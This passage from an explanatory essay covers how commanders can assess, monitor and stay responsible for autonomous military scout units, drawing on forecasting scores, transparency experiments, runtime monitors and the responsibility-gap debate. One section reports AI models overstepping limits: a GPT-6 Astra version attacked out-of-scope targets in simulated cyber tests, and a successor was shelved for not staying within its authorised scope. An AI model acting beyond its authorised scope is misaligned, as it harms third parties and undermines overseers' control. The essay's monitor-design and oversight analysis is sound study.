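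Predictions made at 2200 can be out of date by midnight. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a robot that compares what it observes with what its model predicted, and recalculates its confidence when a quick statistical test finds too large a difference. If a messenger scout expects to cover ten kilometres in 20 minutes but takes five minutes over the first kilometre instead of two, it should revise its expected travel time to 50 minutes and recalculate its chance of beating a radio message sent at 0300. The researchers demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery task, so we don't yet know whether it works on a muddy riverbank with an enemy nearby.

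Errors in a unit's model carry over into its predictions. Scouts that take "column" to mean only "tanks" will simulate a night in which lorries pass, find nothing to report, and predict success with great confidence. The alignment factor is supposed to catch this, but the unit would need evidence of what the commander meant beyond its own reading of the order. Self-assessment is better suited to faults that show up in the unit's own data, such as a slow wheel or an iced lens. The commander should still check the unit's predictions against what happens.

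### Scoring the predictions

The *Brier score* measures how good a set of probability forecasts was. For each forecast, subtract the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) from the stated probability and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and lower is better. Suppose the scouts predict their chance of success before five missions:

| Mission | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
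|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The squares add up to 0.80, so the score is 0.80/5 = 0.16. Someone who knew only that the scouts would succeed three times in five and forecast 0.6 every time would score 0.24. The scouts' forecasts were better because they were less confident before the failures than before the successes.

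A unit can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating. If its true chance of success is 0.7 and it reports 0.7, it will score 0.21 on average. If it reports 0.9, its average score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. This makes the score a sensible basis for training a unit to forecast honestly, or for comparing suppliers.

The score also separates forecasts that are merely calibrated from those that are also informative. The scouts in the earlier example succeeded on 95% of clear nights and 57% of foggy ones, or 76% overall. Forecasting 76% every night gives an average score of 0.182, while forecasting 95% or 57% according to the weather lowers it to 0.146.

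Five missions are far too few to judge a forecaster. If the fourth had failed, the scouts' score would have risen from 0.16 to 0.32, worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always forecasting 0.5. Engineers need hundreds of forecasts, most of them from simulation, and the simulated nights must resemble real ones.

### The record of language-model agents

Public evidence on whether language-model agents finish their tasks comes mainly from computer work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% time horizon was 27 minutes.

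The two numbers imply that the odds of success fell by about a third each time the task doubled in length. Extrapolating this pattern to shorter tasks suggests that the model would be 90% reliable only on tasks of up to about 7 minutes, and 95% reliable only on tasks of up to about 2 minutes. Newer models have much longer horizons. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, about the longest that its tasks can measure. But a commander who hears that an agent "can do 16-hour tasks" still needs to ask how often it succeeds at them.

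A commander can't convert these time horizons into a chance of success at the river. A watch from 2200 to 0600 lasts eight hours, but most of it is waiting, and a soldier needs only seconds to decide what an engine noise means. METR's tasks also don't involve mud or an enemy.

A model that is better at finishing tasks isn't necessarily better at staying within their limits. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on simulated cyber tasks in which an agent could attack targets outside its assignment. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The testers had switched off some of OpenAI's safeguards, so these aren't the rates ordinary users would see.

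The same month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision shows that the problem was serious enough to stop a commercial launch, but it doesn't give a commander a failure rate to use in the formulas above.

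None of these results measures how often a scout would cross the river or break radio silence. A scout has fewer ways to exceed its orders than an agent with access to a computer network, and engineers can remove some of them, for instance by disabling the transmitter. Still, the comparison between the two OpenAI models is a reason not to assume that a newer model will respect constraints as well as the version it replaces. Testers should count broken constraints separately from failed tasks. If an updated agent reports 90 columns in 100 on time but crosses the river in 8 of those 90 runs, its success rate is 82%, but a test that checked only the reports would put it at 90%.

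## Checking the unit during the mission

Once the scouts leave at 2200, the commander starts to get evidence about this mission, beyond the test results from earlier nights, and can correct mistakes until radio silence begins at 0100. How much the commander learns in those three hours depends on what the scouts report. If they report only their positions, the commander can see where a scout is, but not whether it is following a column, avoiding a bog or lost.

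### Three levels of report

The US Army Research Laboratory has a model of what a machine should tell the person supervising it, called *situation-awareness-based agent transparency*, or SAT. Jessie Chen and colleagues published it in 2014. It builds on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, comprehends it, and projects what will happen next. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe three matching levels of information about a machine:

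| Level | What the unit reports | A scout's report at 2345 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its present goal, action and plan | "Moving north along the west bank to look at the ford." |
| 2 | Its reasons | "I hear engines to the north, the map shows a ford there, and the order lets two scouts leave the crossing." |
| 3 | Its forecast, with the uncertainty | "I should arrive in six minutes. There is a 60% chance of a column. Eleven scouts remain at the crossing." |

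Each level can expose a different mistake. The first would show a scout heading for the wrong ford. The second can expose a wrong reason for an action that fits the order, if the commander knows that the engines belong to the battalion's own supply lorries. With the third, the commander can check the scout's progress against its own forecast. If the scout hasn't arrived after fifteen minutes, either the ground is worse than its map suggests or something has happened to it.

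Some units cannot fill in the second row accurately, because a learned policy has no explicit rules to cite and a language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

### Experiments on transparency

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had people direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles through 24 short missions. For each mission, a software agent proposed two plans and recommended one. The recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions because the agent lacked outside information such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. Participants saw only the first level of information in eight missions, the first two levels in another eight, and all three in the rest.

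As the level of transparency increased, the participants accepted fewer bad plans and rejected fewer good ones. Earlier research had found that transparency raised workload and response time, but neither rose here. The experiment's design favored transparency, though, because the participants had information that the agent lacked, so seeing its reasons could show them what it had missed.

Stowers and colleagues then tested the forecast with and without its uncertainty. According to Barnes and colleagues, adding the uncertainty improved people's decisions, mostly by helping them reject the agent's plan when the other one was better. It didn't significantly raise their trust. In experiments with a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad, showing the uncertainty brought no clear benefit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a later study with uncrewed vehicles, found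 that people used advice better when they could see the reasoning behind it, but not when they could see how confident the system was. A scout that reports "60%" may therefore be of little help to an officer who doesn't know what that figure is based on.

More recent experiments raise doubts about the main benefit. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), 73 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles in each of 150 missions. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 80% of the time. The basic display showed how the program weighted speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. The fuller display also showed how the program had scored each vehicle, so a careful reader could spot a factor it had missed or miscalculated.

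With the fuller display, students accepted 92% of the good recommendations, compared with 88% with the basic display. They were no better at rejecting bad recommendations, and became more inclined to agree with the program whatever it recommended. If the program gave good advice in 80 of 100 missions, the fuller display would prevent about three wrong rejections but would not reliably help students reject the bad advice in the other 20.

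A second experiment with 88 students, closer in design to the group's earlier ones, also showed no significant overall gain in telling good advice from bad, though the students made correct decisions faster. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined six of their experiments, the fuller display improved accuracy and speed and reduced workload. But accuracy rose because people accepted good advice more often, and they again tended more strongly to agree. This conflicts with Mercado's result, possibly because Mercado's agent was wrong almost twice as often, which gave people more reason to check it.

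Both 2025 experiments also let students decide when to see the fuller display. They asked for it on only about 40% of missions, and their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. They asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. The bonus was at most 30 Australian dollars, so officers with lives at stake might behave differently.

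The commander might avoid the pull towards agreement by removing the recommendation and keeping the information. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Without a recommendation, the students were better at noticing that the system's information was wrong, but they chose vehicles more slowly and less accurately. Extra information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it. As a compromise, an officer could look at a scout's data before its proposal, though neither experiment tested that order.

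These students each had only one task, but Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators managing several cockpit-style tasks at once, with automation that could take over some of them. Displays that explained the automation's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next. The aviators did best when they had plain displays and could choose when to hand over a task. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing the explanations only on demand or in certain phases of flight.

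A battalion commander at midnight probably resembles the aviators more than the students. But the students were reluctant to ask for information, so it would be risky to send reports only on request. The scouts could send a short first-level report by default and automatically add reasons and a forecast when they depart from the rehearsed plan. Brevity also matters because, in the Army laboratory's convoy simulations, short written explanations reduced people's overreliance on an agent, while unnecessary information made their performance worse.

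The type of vehicle also affects workload. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, October 2026) reports that 18 people felt less aware of hazards and had a higher workload when they monitored a simulated drone than when they monitored a ground vehicle. Hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight positions on the ground for the ground vehicle. A vest that vibrated on the side of the danger improved awareness ratings without adding to workload. Participants rated their own awareness, so the ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

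### Runtime monitors

Nobody can read twelve scouts' reports all night, so engineers can give part of the job to a *runtime monitor*, a separate program that compares a unit's behaviour with stated rules while the unit operates. It works in five steps:

1. Before the mission, software converts each rule, already written in temporal logic, into a small machine with a few states, such as "no column waiting for a report" and "report due".
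2. During the mission, the monitor reads the facts that the rule mentions, such as the time, the scout's position and whether the transmitter is on.
3. It updates its state, perhaps once a second.
4. It gives a verdict on the rule: satisfied, violated or undecided.
5. If the verdict calls for it, the monitor raises an alarm or takes control away from the main program.

A rule is *violated* once the scout can no longer meet it, and *satisfied* once the scout can no longer break it. Until either happens, the verdict is *undecided*.

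| Rule | Becomes violated | Becomes satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Stay west of the river | When the scout crosses | At 0600 |
| No radio signals from 0100 to 0300 | At the first transmission in those hours | At 0300 |
| Report a column within five minutes | When five minutes pass without a report | At 0600, if no report is still due |

"Undecided" is therefore the normal verdict for most of the night and no cause for alarm. If the order had no end time, the monitor could never report the first rule as satisfied, because the scout could still cross the river later.

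A "violated" result comes too late to keep the scout out of the river, so engineers also need an earlier warning. A scout moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 8 metres between one check and the next. If it needs 12 metres to stop and its position estimate may be off by 10, the monitor must react while the scout is still 30 metres from the water. For the reporting rule, an alarm after four minutes would leave one minute to send the message.

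### Switching to a safe behaviour

Engineers often pair a sophisticated program with a simple one that can take over when the monitor detects danger, in what they call a Simplex architecture. The sophisticated program drives the scout until it gets too close to the river. A switch then gives control to the simple program, which only brakes, keeps the scout still and leaves the radio as it is. Engineers can test such a program far more thoroughly than a language model or a learned policy. The switch should return control only once the main program has a route away from the water. Otherwise, the scout will keep driving towards the river and stopping.

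Whether stopping is safe depends on what the unit was doing. A scout that stops on the bank can still watch the crossing, but a messenger that stops halfway leaves the battalion without a warning, and an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. Before the mission, the commander should know each unit's fallback behaviour and how it would affect the task.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If twelve scouts are each checked once a second, that makes 345,600 checks in eight hours. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the scouts will make three or four needless stops a night between them. Engineers could require three alarming readings in a row, which would nearly eliminate false alarms from one-second glitches. But the extra two seconds would add 17 metres to the distance at which the monitor has to start reacting, and a position error that lasts a minute would still cause a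 false alarm.

### What a monitor cannot see

If the scouts watch the empty crossing all night while a column uses the northern ford, the monitor still returns three verdicts of "satisfied" at 0600, because its rules don't include the purpose of the order.

The monitor also depends on accurate inputs. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals could make a scout's receiver give a position 200 metres too far west. Both the scout's own system and the monitor would then show the scout on dry land while it drove into the river. Similarly, if the camera software counts nine lorries where there are ten, the monitor records no column and does not flag a missing report.

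Separate sources of data help the monitor catch errors. It could compare the satellite position with the distance the wheels have turned, or use a second camera program to look for water ahead. As with extra scouts, this helps only against errors that the sources don't share. When the sources disagree, the monitor also has to determine which is right, and the cautious choice, stopping, has the drawbacks already described.

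### When the link fails

The monitors run on the scouts, so they keep working during the planned silence, but they can't send anything to the commander. Jamming, hills or a broken aerial can also cut the link unexpectedly. Hepworth and colleagues argue that any method of command that needs a constant link is fragile against an enemy who will try to cut it, and that delegating decisions to the unit makes command more resilient.

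The commander can set out what the unit may do alone in an advance control directive. The philosopher Kate Devitt took this idea from the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer speak for themselves. A directive for the scouts might read:

| While nobody can reach the scouts | Permission or duty | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the crossing | Duty | 0600 |
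| Send a named scout to the battalion with a warning | Permission | 0600 |
| Send up to two scouts to look at other fords | Permission | 0330, or when a friendly patrol enters the area |
| Break the radio silence | Forbidden | 0300 |

An authority should expire when the facts that justified it may no longer hold. The commander can let scouts visit the northern ford until 0330 because no friendly troops will be there before 0345. From then on, a patrol might mistake a scout for an enemy vehicle. The duty to watch the crossing doesn't depend on when friendly troops arrive, so it lasts until morning. If every authority expired at once, the enemy could end the whole watch by jamming communications past the deadline.

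The directive also has to cover a scout that is halfway to the ford when its permission ends. Turning back could take it through the danger area at the wrong time, so it is better to let a scout set out only if it can return by 0330.

Weapons need narrower permissions. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as Barnes and colleagues quote it, required semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that, if they lost contact, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The scouts are unarmed, but a commander could apply the same principle to any action that might harm friendly troops.

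### What silence tells the commander

After 0300 the scouts are free to transmit, and suppose the order requires a routine report at 0305. None comes. The commander had been 90% confident that the scouts were working properly. From earlier nights, the staff know that hills and jamming block this report 30% of the time even when the scouts are well. If the scouts have failed, they miss it 90% of the time. (A scout with a ruined camera might still send one.)

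Bayes' rule combines these figures:

P(well | silence) = P(silence | well) × P(well) / P(silence)

= (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.36 = 0.75

In 100 such nights, the scouts would be well on 90 and silent on 27 of those. They would have failed on the other 10 and be silent on 9 of those. They would therefore be well on 27 of the 36 silent nights, or three in four. The silence is a reason to worry, but the scouts are probably still all right. A report would have raised the commander's confidence to 63/64, or about 98%.

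During the planned silence the sum comes out differently. Scouts that are well send nothing between 0100 and 0300, and scouts that have failed send nothing either, so both probabilities are 1:

(1 × 0.9) / (1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) = 0.9

Hearing nothing at 0200 is therefore no reason to lose confidence. Confidence may still fall with time, because scouts can break down. If 2% of working scouts fail each hour, it falls from 90% to about 86% over the two hours, whether or not the commander is listening.

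A second missed report at 0320 would lower 75% to 50%, but only if its chance of getting through didn't depend on the first. A hill that blocked the signal at 0305 will probably still block it at 0320, so the second silence would be little further evidence of a problem. The scouts can make the attempts less dependent on each other by moving to higher ground or changing frequency between them. With good enough arrangements, working scouts might fail to get through only 5% of the time. A missed report would then be much stronger evidence of a problem, and would lower the commander's confidence from 90% to 33%.

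The number of units that go silent also helps the staff work out the cause. If one scout out of twelve doesn't report, it has probably broken down or met the enemy. If all twelve go silent in the same minute, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as jamming, a software fault or the battalion's own receiver. The staff can check the receiver first, since that takes a minute and puts nobody at risk.

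### Changing an order in mid-mission

At 0030 headquarters learns that an enemy unit that locates radio transmitters will stay near the river until 0330, half an hour longer than expected, so the scouts must keep radio silence until then. If ten scouts receive the change and two don't, those two will correctly follow their original orders and send routine reports at 0305, which may draw artillery fire onto the bank.

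The risk grows with the number of units. If each scout has an independent 90% chance of receiving a message, all twelve receive it only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Sending it twice raises this to 89%, and three times to 99%. Headquarters therefore needs replies as well as repetition:

1. Headquarters sends the complete new order, with a version number, the time it takes effect and a digital signature that the enemy can't forge.
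2. Each scout replies with the version number, restates the change, and describes what it would now do if a column came at 0310.
3. An officer checks the answers and sends the order again to any scout that hasn't replied.
4. Once all twelve have answered correctly, headquarters announces that the new version is in force.

The question about 0310 is included because the old and new orders lead to different answers. Under the old order, a scout would transmit, while under the new one it would send a messenger if the journey takes less than twenty minutes and otherwise wait to use the radio. A scout that only repeats "silence until 0330" might still have its old plan loaded.

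The procedure can't remove all doubt. After a scout replies, it has no way to confirm that its reply arrived. Headquarters can acknowledge the reply, but then doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and so on. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and have proved that no number of messages solves it if any message can be lost. The commander can still choose what a scout does when it lacks confirmation. A scout that has received the new order but no confirmation that it is in force should obey the stricter version and stay silent until 0330. If headquarters has cancelled the change, a warning may arrive half an hour late, but that would probably do less harm than an artillery strike.

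The two scouts that heard nothing remain a danger, and headquarters knows which they are. Before 0100 it can ask a neighbouring scout to pass the order on. After 0100 it can keep transmitting, because the scouts can still listen during the silence, though they won't reply. It should use a transmitter far from the battalion in case the enemy locates that one too.

New wording sent late at night also undoes some of the earlier checks, because nobody has rehearsed it. For changes that somebody foresaw, it is safer to use what Barnes and colleagues call *plays*, ready-made solutions that an operator can call during a mission. If the staff had rehearsed "play 3: extend the silence by thirty minutes", headquarters would need to send only the play's number, and the scouts would already have shown how they respond to it.

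### How many units one person can manage

Every report, alarm and reply takes up somebody's attention. *Neglect time* is how long a unit can work acceptably before it needs attention again, and *interaction time* is how long a person takes to deal with it. The *fan-out* is the number of units that one person can manage:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each scout can work alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of an operator's time, the operator can manage 10/2 + 1 = 6 scouts. While the operator deals with one, the other five work alone. For the operator to manage all twelve, each scout would have to work alone for 22 minutes, or the operator would have to finish with each one in about 55 seconds.

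This is the best case, because it assumes the operator turns to each scout at the right moment. A later version of the formula adds the time a unit spends waiting for the operator to notice it. With one minute of waiting, the fan-out falls from 6 to 10/(2 + 1) + 1, or about 4.

Barnes and colleagues add the more basic objection that these measures are useful only when the demands on the operator are predictable, which they often aren't in combat. The scouts' demands tend to come all at once, which an average fan-out of six doesn't show. When a column appears, all twelve scouts may send the operator a question in the same minute. If each answer takes two minutes, the last scout gets its answer after 24 minutes, and only the first two get theirs within the five-minute deadline.

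To reduce the number of conversations, the operator can address the swarm as a group and get one answer for all twelve scouts, or use another program as an intermediary. In the Army laboratory's RoboLeader experiments, a software agent supervised several vehicles, suggested changes when something unexpected happened, and reported to one human operator. With either method, the operator gets a summary instead of a separate answer from each scout. If the summary is "eleven scouts normal, one delayed", the operator may never learn that the delayed scout was the only one that had gone to look at the ford.

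Gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in controlling their own attention also affected how well operators performed in those experiments, so a headquarters that staffs every post by the same formula will overload some operators and underuse others.

### Time to review a decision

Having a person approve a unit's decision is useful only if there is time to find out whether the decision is wrong. Suppose a scout asks permission to take three others to the northern ford just before radio silence begins at 0100. The request takes one minute to arrive. An officer then needs four minutes to ask the battalion whether its own lorries are in the area, which is the only step that could reveal a mistake. The commander takes one minute to decide, and the answer takes one minute to get back. The whole process takes seven minutes, so a request sent after 0053 can't be properly reviewed before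 the silence. The commander can still say yes at 0055, but only by skipping the call to the battalion.

Short deadlines also change how people use a machine's advice. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people judged whether faces matched, with help from a simulated recognition system, and were most likely to follow it when they had the least time. They did better with its help than alone, but at every time limit they were less accurate than the system would have been without them. The system made few errors, which favours it in that comparison, but the result shows that adding a hurried reviewer can make decisions worse.

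Ukraine has faced this on a much larger scale. Its Avengers software searches video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. People still validate the targets and decide how to use scarce munitions. At that maximum rate, there is a new identification about every 50 seconds, day and night. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 1,000 hours a week, the work of 20 analysts at 50 hours each. The article warns that exhausted staff may approve recommendations they can't properly re-evaluate. It gives no figures for how often this happens or how often Avengers is wrong.

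Ukraine's Octopus interceptor detects and destroys incoming drones without asking a person to approve each one. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass attack, more people could die if the interceptor had to wait for approvals than if it fired under rules that people had set beforehand. That is plausible where nearly everything in the air is a hostile drone, but it stops being true when friendly aircraft share the sky, as they did in 2003 when Patriot batteries shot some of them down. Barnes and colleagues describe how some missile defences let an operator overrule the system until a critical moment, after which it fires by itself.

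Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission heard about the same problem on 16 September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that one person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon wants faster decisions. Its 2023 AI adoption strategy lists "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among its aims. A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

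Speed doesn't always rule out review. If software finds a target in two minutes instead of two hours and the target will stay in place, an officer could spend the time saved checking it. Review becomes difficult when headquarters uses all of that time to strike more targets, or when the target will be gone in five minutes. Testimony about shorter decisions doesn't show which case applies, so a commander should ask before accepting that there is no time to check.

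The Cipher Brief recommends reserving individual human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions, and stating for each type of mission where people will and won't intervene. At the river, the commander might keep the decision to abandon the crossing, since it seldom comes up and merits seven minutes' thought. The scouts could choose which permitted route a messenger takes.

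## How much confidence is enough, and who answers for it

At 2200 the commander has to decide whether to send the scouts. By then the tests and rehearsals should have produced an estimate of the chance that the mission will succeed. Whether the estimate is high enough depends on how bad a failure would be.

### A threshold for sending the unit

Let P be the chance of success, B the benefit of success and L the loss from failure, with both measured against keeping the scouts in camp. On average, sending them is worth

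P × B − (1 − P) × L

which is more than zero when

P > L / (L + B)

If failure would do four times as much harm as success would do good, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The scouts in the earlier example, which had a 0.76 chance of success, should therefore stay in camp. The threshold would fall to 0.5 if the harm only equalled the good, and rise to 0.99 if the harm were 99 times as large.

A commander can lower the confidence needed by making failure matter less, for instance by keeping a foot patrol at the same crossing as the scouts. That may be quicker than improving the scouts.

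Few officers could put a number on the loss of a battalion, but they can work backwards from P. At P = 0.76, sending the scouts makes sense only if the loss from failure is less than 0.76/0.24, or about 3.2, times the benefit of success. An officer may be able to say whether failure would be much worse than that, even without a figure for either.

The formula also shows what a check is worth. In the earlier example, there was a 0.8 chance that the scouts had understood their order. They would succeed 90% of the time if they had and 20% if they hadn't. Suppose a rehearsal could reveal for certain which was the case. With L still four times B, the commander would send the scouts only if they had understood, for an average gain of

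0.8 × (0.9 × B − 0.1 × 4B) = 0.4B

Without the rehearsal, the better choice is to keep the scouts in camp and gain nothing. The rehearsal is therefore worth up to 0.4B even if it doesn't improve them. A real rehearsal is worth less because its result is less conclusive.

### Limits that no benefit can buy

The threshold gives every kind of failure the same weight. Suppose the scouts carried machine guns, and one way to fail was to fire on civilians. However much weight the commander gave that failure, a large enough benefit would outweigh it.

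The law of war doesn't allow this exchange. A commander may not direct an attack at civilians, however useful it would be. The law does allow an attack on a military target if the expected incidental harm to civilians isn't excessive compared with the military advantage, but this balancing test covers only the side effects of an otherwise lawful attack.

A commander therefore needs a second test, which requires the chance of breaching each legal constraint to stay below a limit that doesn't rise with the benefit. Suppose one armed unit succeeds on 95% of missions but unlawfully fires on civilians on 2%, while another succeeds on 85% and unlawfully fires on civilians on 0.05%. If L is four times B, the first unit is worth 0.75B on average and the second 0.25B. But if the limit is 0.1%, the commander can send only the second unit.

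The limit on the chance of a breach can't be zero, because no number of tests can show that the chance is zero. Even showing that breaches happen on fewer than 0.1% of missions takes about 3,000 trials without a breach. Engineers can often do better by removing the means to commit one, for example by disabling the scouts' transmitter or leaving the guns behind.

Any limit above zero is arguably still a trade-off, since it accepts some breaches for the sake of having the unit. An army that tolerated no chance of a breach couldn't send soldiers either. But an officer who can trade breaches against a mission's value can accept more risk when the mission is urgent, and a fixed limit prevents that. Whoever sets the limit also has to consider the whole campaign, because with a 0.1% chance of a breach per mission, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 independent missions is 63%.

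### Why the commander needs reasonable grounds

A commander might send the scouts without knowing much about them, and the night might go well. The case for saying that the commander still did wrong runs as follows:

1. A commander who sends out a unit answers for what it does in carrying out the order.
2. Nobody should expose others to a serious risk of wrongful harm without reasonable grounds for thinking the risk acceptably low.
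3. A unit that breaks its constraints can cause such harm.
4. Once the unit is out of contact, the commander can't stop it, and it has no conscience or fear of punishment to restrain it.
5. The commander must therefore have reasonable grounds, before sending the unit, to expect that it will keep its orders.

The first premise is already part of mission command, in which commanders delegate authority but remain responsible. The argument depends mainly on the second. Devitt, the philosopher who proposed advance control directives, lists the usual conditions for moral responsibility. A person must be able to decide freely and must reasonably be able to foresee the consequences. Taken alone, these conditions could excuse a commander who never asked how the scouts treat civilians, since the commander could claim that nobody had foreseen the result. The second premise removes this excuse because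 it treats the failure to ask as a fault in itself. Similarly, a driver who sets off without checking doubtful brakes is at fault even if the brakes hold.

Criminal law is harder to apply to machines. A superior can be guilty of subordinates' crimes if the superior knew or should have known about them and failed to act. But a machine can't commit a crime, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that the commander's own decision to use it was criminal, for instance because it was reckless.

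The fourth premise may exaggerate the contrast with people. Soldiers commit crimes despite having consciences, and a commander may have better data about a machine than about a lieutenant who arrived last week. But when a machine receives the order, there is no second person who might refuse it or notice that something is badly wrong, so the commander's grounds for confidence have to be good enough without that safeguard.

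The decision is harder when it is urgent, because keeping a unit in camp can also get people killed. In a memo on drone defences signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That seems right. If hostile drones are ten minutes away, a short test record may justify switching on an interceptor, even though the same record would be too thin in a quiet week. But the commander still needs to know what the record covers, since friendly aircraft may be overhead too.

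### Whether a certificate is enough

No commander can test everything personally. Officers rely on other people's word that a bridge will bear a tank, and it would be odd to forbid them to do the same with software. A certificate can give reasonable grounds for confidence if competent testers examined the same version of the unit, in conditions like those of the mission, and counted violations of constraints separately from failures to complete the task. The commander also has to know the certificate's limits.

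A certificate can't cover tonight's order, which was written after the unit was tested. It is evidence of how well the unit carries out orders it has understood, and perhaps of how well it understands orders of that type. The commander needs separate evidence that the scouts have correctly interpreted "stay west of the river" given this map and this week's floods.

Hegseth's memo relies heavily on certification. If one service or agency has already cleared a component, a configuration or a use, others must use its documents to speed up their own approvals. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. Reusing results saves time and avoids pointless duplication, but it adds no new evidence that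 a system works. Suppose a commander thinks there is an 80% chance that a system is good, and testers pass 95% of good systems and 30% of bad ones. One pass raises the commander's confidence to 93%. A pass from a second service that tests the system independently, with the same error rates, raises it to 98%. If the second service copies the first one's paperwork instead, the commander's confidence should stay at 93%.

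The certifiers may also be overstretched. In the October GAO survey of ten Pentagon AI projects, four officials said the requirements for their systems weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, KJZZ reported. The division that helps staff apply those principles could hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. A commander who receives a certificate should ask who did the tests and when.

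### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths some autonomous weapons cause. He holds that fighting a war justly requires somebody to be responsible for each death. In his view, the programmers aren't to blame if they warned users that the machine might choose badly, and an autonomous machine is meant to make choices they can't predict. The commander can't predict or control those choices either, so blaming the commander would be unfair. The machine can't be meaningfully punished, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such a weapon. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for adults to control fully but can't bear full responsibility.

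Hepworth and colleagues reply that a machine reaches the battlefield only through a hierarchy of people and a chain of decisions, so there is always a chain of responsibility. This shows that there are people to question, but not that any of them did wrong. If the programmers wrote careful code, the testers followed their manual and the commander read the certificate, each may have behaved reasonably even though the ambulance was set on fire.

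A better reply is that the commander is responsible for taking the risk. Someone who fires into fog can't predict whom the bullet will hit, but still chose to fire. Sparrow accepts that officers take responsibility for risky weapons such as long-range artillery, but thinks this becomes unfair as machines take over more of the choice. His argument is therefore strongest against weapons whose behaviour nobody can estimate. Requiring reasonable grounds also rules out these weapons, because a commander without an estimate shouldn't send them. If commanders followed that rule, the responsibility gap would shrink to cases in which somebody had good grounds and something unlikely happened anyway.

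Such cases will remain, but they also happen in armies without autonomous weapons. After the Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the board of inquiry found causes in the software, the aircraft, the communications and the crew's training. One could say that Sparrow asks for more than ordinary war provides. His defenders can answer that machines might make a rare accident routine.

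Governments can also assign liability in advance, for example by making the state pay whenever its autonomous weapon injures a civilian, whoever was at fault. This would compensate victims and give the army a reason to test its weapons carefully. It wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who thinks somebody should deserve the blame.

### Control, directives and command

*Meaningful human control* is the best-known proposal for keeping somebody responsible. It has no agreed definition. Drawing on surveys by Ekelhof and Eklund, Hepworth and colleagues find four common elements. The operator has enough training and information to make sound decisions about the weapon. Someone has the ability and the time to intervene. Designers and testers have made the weapon predictable and reliable. Finally, a system of accountability covers the weapon from design to disposal.

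On this view the commander must know what the unit is doing, and enough about its surroundings to notice a mistake in time. At the river nobody could know this between 0100 and 0300. A strict supporter would therefore have to drop the radio silence or make sure the scouts could do no serious harm during it.

Hepworth and colleagues object that an enemy could cut the link, that waiting for a person wastes the machine's speed, and that it is paradoxical to buy autonomous machines and then hold them back. These criticisms are strongest against control that requires constant supervision. A commander can also control a weapon without a radio link by limiting it to one valley, one hour and one type of target. The government experts who discuss autonomous weapons at the UN have moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is more flexible but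 no clearer.

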